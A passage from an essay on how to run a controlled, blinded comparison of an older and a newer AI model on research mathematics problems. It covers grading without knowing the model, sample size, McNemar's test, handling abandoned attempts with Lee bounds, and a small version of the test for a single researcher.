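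Each attempt needs a limit on both time and cost. First Proof's second round allowed 24 hours for all ten problems but set no limit on tokens. The organisers found that harnesses could improve on their underlying models only at substantial expense. The tester should record how much each attempt had cost by the time it succeeded, so that readers can work out the result for any smaller budget.

Finally, the tester logs every abandoned attempt with the reason, and counts it as a failure in the arm it was drawn into. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving out abandoned attempts can change the success rate a lot. In First Proof's third round, Siege, a system built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit answers to five of the ten problems. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), the organisers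 scored those five as zero, and Siege got three problems right. Its success rate was 30%, but it would have been 60% if the organisers had counted only the five problems it submitted answers to.

Crashes unrelated to the model are an exception. The tester should decide beforehand which faults allow a rerun, because afterwards she would be tempted to find a technical excuse for the model she prefers.

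### The same harness or the best one

The hardest choice is whether to give both models the same harness. If the tools, prompts and limits are identical, any difference in results beyond chance comes from the change of model under those conditions. This is the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether the models themselves have improved. But a researcher deciding whether to try again wants to know how the best system available today compares with the best she could have had with GPT-4o, even if GPT-4o can't run the newer system's harness.

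Suppose GPT-4o succeeds on 5% of problems in a plain chat window and the newer model succeeds on 12%. With the best harness for each model, they succeed on 8% and 24%. The correct gain is 7 percentage points in the chat window and 16 with the harnesses.

The tester should compare the models twice, once with the same tools and once with each model using the tools it can handle, and report both results. Without the first result, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from the model. The first result alone may miss much of what users gain from tools that the older model can't handle.

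If each model gets its best harness, a tester excited about the newer one may spend much more time on its prompts than on GPT-4o's. She can prevent this by spending the same number of hours on each model and using a separate set of practice problems. She should also give both models the same web access. In First Proof's third round, three of the five systems ran with web search on.

### Grading without knowing the model

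At least two specialists grade each answer without knowing which model produced it. In its second round, First Proof labelled the solutions with random animal names, and only the editors knew which system each name stood for. Referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passing.

The line between minor and major revisions decides whether an answer passes, so it needs an exact rule. Abouzaid and colleagues counted revisions as minor if the referee was confident enough that a competent mathematician could fix the error that nobody would need to review the correction. They also told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for poor writing or missing citations, since otherwise a model could gain marks just by writing better.

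Most evidence on how much blinding matters comes from medicine. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined studies in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the outcomes of the same trials. Across 83 trials, unblinded assessors rated treatments more favourably, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86. If graders favoured the newer model to the same extent, a true result of 5% for the older model and 20% for the newer one would look like 5% and about 22.5%.

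That error is modest, but it may be larger when the outcome is a matter of judgment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a ratio of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, which would turn the 20% into 28%. The 0.64 comes from a single study and is imprecise, and the same review found almost no effect when it analysed objective and subjective outcomes together. Deciding whether a long argument is repairable is fairly subjective, but if Lean accepts a proof, the grader only has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one.

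### Can graders recognise the model?

A grader may be able to recognise a model from its writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked language models to identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by 34 other models. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The models that did best associated GPT models with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and spaces around dashes, and Gemini with clichés and stacked adjectives.

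If the tester compares two OpenAI models, knowing the company doesn't help the grader tell them apart. Naming the exact model was much harder than naming the company, though older models were easier to identify. Opus 5.5 named the correct model for about half of the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, and for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. GPT-4o is older than all of these models, so it may well be the easier of the two to recognise.

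Technical answers probably contain fewer of these cues, but they have others. A short answer with no calculations suggests GPT-4o, and a reference to a 2026 paper rules it out unless the model had web access or the packet mentioned the paper. The tester can put all answers into the same document template and set a page limit. She could also have a third model rewrite them all in one style, but that model might correct a faulty step or introduce an error. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting with AI only partly protected human authors' anonymity.

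Whatever she does, she should check whether it worked. After grading each answer, the grader guesses "older", "newer" or "don't know". For the answers from one model, the Bang blinding index is

(correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all responses.

The blinding index is 0 if the grader guesses at random and 1 if every guess is right. With 24 correct guesses, 8 wrong ones and 8 "don't know" responses, the index is (24 − 8) ÷ 40 = 0.4, so the blinding has partly failed.

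A few guesses give only a rough answer. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back*, a small trial of a hands-on treatment, the assessors' indices were close to zero, at 0.09 for one group and −0.10 for the other, but the confidence intervals extended to 0.30 and −0.29.

A high index also doesn't prove that graders recognized the model by its style. A grader who finds a correct proof may guess "newer" because she expects the newer model to be better. The tester can avoid this problem by looking only at wrong answers. If graders can still tell which model wrote those, they are probably using something other than correctness. They could still be noticing that one model's mistakes are more sophisticated, so it helps to ask them to write down the reason for each guess.

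### How many problems?

The standard calculation starts with the smallest difference that the tester wants to be able to detect. Suppose the true success rates are 5% and 20%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (this chance is called the power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally good. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p is their average, the number of problems in each arm is

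n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. For rates of 5% and 20%, n is about 75, so our tester needs 15 researchers with ten problems each. If two specialists both check one answer per problem and each check takes an hour, they need 300 hours in total.

Detecting smaller gains takes far more problems, about 435 per arm for a rise from 5% to 10%. The AI trial guidelines also recommend a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims, which raises the earlier figure of 75 to about 128. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, does this kind of calculation and can simulate cases where the same problems are hard for both models.

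More attempts per problem are a poor substitute for more problems. If three attempts at each problem were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 14% with the older model and 49% with the newer one, and 28 problems per arm would be enough. But specialists would have to check 84 answers per arm instead of 75, and repeated attempts at a hard problem tend to fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the score by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

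The tester also should not count repeats of a problem, or different versions of it, as separate evidence. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled when he accounted for questions that shared a passage. Ten variations on one lemma may therefore provide little more evidence than one problem.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes from a practice run with volunteers that seeking statistical power in uplift studies makes no sense, because understanding how AI changes people's behaviour is more useful than getting a single yes or no. Detailed observation could explain why a researcher made no progress with a model, but it can't distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 20%, which is the disagreement this trial is meant to settle.

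### Giving both models the same problems

The tester needs fewer problems if both models attempt each one. This works best when the models work alone from the packet, because a researcher who had already seen one model's attempt would use what she learned when working with the second.

Suppose both models attempt 40 problems. Nine are solved only by the newer model, one only by GPT-4o, and the rest by both or neither. McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses only the ten problems on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of these ten would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is

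2 × (1 + 10) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

The result would therefore be unlikely if the models were equally good. If both models also solved one other problem, their totals would be 2 and 10 out of 40. Testing each model on a separate set of 40 problems would give a p-value of about 0.025 with the same totals, but it would require 80 problems instead of 40.

Forty problems are still too few to detect a difference reliably. If GPT-4o's true success rate is 5% and the newer model's is 20%, the chance of a significant result is only about 40% when their successes are unrelated, and 57% when the newer model solves everything that GPT-4o solves. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 50 to 80 problems, depending on how much their successes overlap. Miller shows that pairing the two models' results on each problem helps more when the models agree on which problems are easy, but there is little such agreement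 when both models fail most of the time.

The tester can check her whole procedure by entering GPT-4o twice under different names, so that the true difference is known to be zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this kind of null test. If the graders find one copy clearly better than the other, something other than the model is probably affecting the scores.

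### When attempts are missing

Some researchers will leave early even if the study requires a minimum number of attempts. Suppose each arm has 100 problems, with one attempt planned for each. Researchers attempt 50 problems with the older model and solve five, and they attempt 70 with the newer model and solve 20.

Counting the missing attempts as failures gives success rates of 5% for the older model and 20% for the newer one. These rates correctly measure how often assigning each model led to a solution, but they depend on the researchers' patience as well as on the models. The missing attempts might have succeeded if the researchers had continued. Depending on how many would have, the older model's rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, and the newer model's from 20% to 50%. The older model could therefore be better by as much as 35 percentage points or worse by as much as 45, so the data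 can't rank the two without further assumptions.

These are worst-case bounds, which *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) traces to work by the economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski. They assume nothing about why attempts are missing. The newer model is certainly better on these 200 problems only if its lowest possible success rate is above the older model's highest. Since the older model solved five problems and the newer one solved 20, fewer than 15 attempts can be missing from the older model's arm. The tester should therefore put most of her effort into keeping people working with the older model, because they are the most likely to leave.

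Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, are narrower because they also assume monotonicity, which *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains as everyone responding in the same direction. In our example, this means that a researcher who would attempt a problem with the older model would also attempt it with the newer one. The bounds then apply only to problems that researchers would attempt whichever model they had.

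Researchers attempted 50 of the 100 problems in the older model's arm, and the model solved 10% of those 50. Because the problems were assigned at random, about 50 of the 100 in the newer model's arm should also be problems that researchers would attempt with the older model. Researchers attempted 70 with the newer model, so they attempted about 20 only because the model was newer, but we don't know which ones. The newer model solved 20 of the 70. If those were the 20 extra problems, it solved none of the other 50. If it failed on all the extra problems, it solved 20 of the other 50, or 40%. On problems that researchers would attempt with either model, the newer model is therefore somewhere between 10 percentage points worse and 30 points better.

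| How to treat missing attempts | Older model | Newer model | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10% | 29% | +19 |
| Count them as failures | 5% | 20% | +15 |
| Worst-case bounds | 5% to 55% | 20% to 50% | −35 to +45 |
| Lee bounds (problems attempted with either model) | 10% | 0% to 40% | −10 to +30 |

The Lee bounds are still too wide to rank the models here, and neither set of bounds includes the uncertainty from having only 100 problems per arm. The monotonicity assumption could also be false, since some researchers might abandon the newer model because it is slow, even though they would have finished with the older one. Okamoto (2023), in *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether monotonicity holds and that the bounds are often too wide to be informative.

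Lee bounds can sometimes still show whether an effect is positive or negative. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, used them because more people in the control group than in the treated group had handed in work. On one task, the treated group scored about five points lower, and the bounds ran from −7.0 to −3.3, so the effect was negative even at the upper bound. On another, the estimated gain was 0.8 points, but the bounds ran from −1.6 to +1.9, so the effect could have been negative.

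When a researcher leaves, the tester can avoid a missing attempt by giving the packet to the assigned model and letting it work alone within the same limits. This shows whether the model could have solved the problem without her, though not what she would have achieved with it.

### A version for one researcher

A single researcher can't run a trial like this, but she can do much better than relying on memory. She can keep a file of about 20 problems on which a model has failed, each with its packet of notes and the exact prompt. Whenever a company releases a major new model, she can run all 20, even if the model fails the first three, using the same prompts and the same number of attempts for each problem.

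She also records how long each answer takes to check, including the wrong ones, to see whether a higher success rate saves her time.

A short script can shuffle the answers and hide the models' names until she has graded everything. If she runs two models once on each problem and spends 15 minutes on each answer, grading takes ten hours. Three attempts per problem would take 30 hours, so one is probably enough unless a program can check the answers.

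A comparison on twenty problems can show only a large improvement. Even if the older model solves none of them, the newer one has to solve at least six for McNemar's test to give a p-value below 0.05. A model with a 20% success rate solves six or more less than a fifth of the time, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the newer model is no better.

The answers to a researcher's test problems may leak. A company might train a later model on her conversations, or another researcher might publish a solution. She can use a service that doesn't keep or train on her data, note when an answer becomes public, and report the results on those problems separately.

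Choosing problems because a model failed on them creates the least obvious weakness. Some of those failures were bad luck, so even the same model would probably do better on a second try, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose GPT-4o has a 25% chance of solving each of 20 problems in a collection of 100, and no chance of solving the other 80. On the first attempt it solves five on average, leaving 95 failures that include 15 problems it could still solve.

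If the researcher picks 20 of those failures at random and runs GPT-4o on them again, it has a 55% chance of solving at least one. If she allows three attempts per problem, it solves an average of 1.8 problems, and the chance of at least one success rises to 85%. This looks like progress compared with her record of no successes in 20, although the model hasn't changed.

In a controlled comparison, a researcher reruns the old model alongside the new one, with the same prompts and number of attempts. If GPT-4o originally solved none of the problems but now solves one, and the new model solves four, the new model's lead is three problems, not four. The old model can be rerun only while it is still available. An open-weight model is a safer baseline because the researcher can download it and run it herself, so no company can withdraw it.

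Rerunning the old model doesn't completely remove the bias, because the file still leaves out problems that GPT-4o solved the first time. A new model might fail some of those, and she wouldn't find out. It is better to put every problem she tries into the file from now on, whether or not the model solves it.
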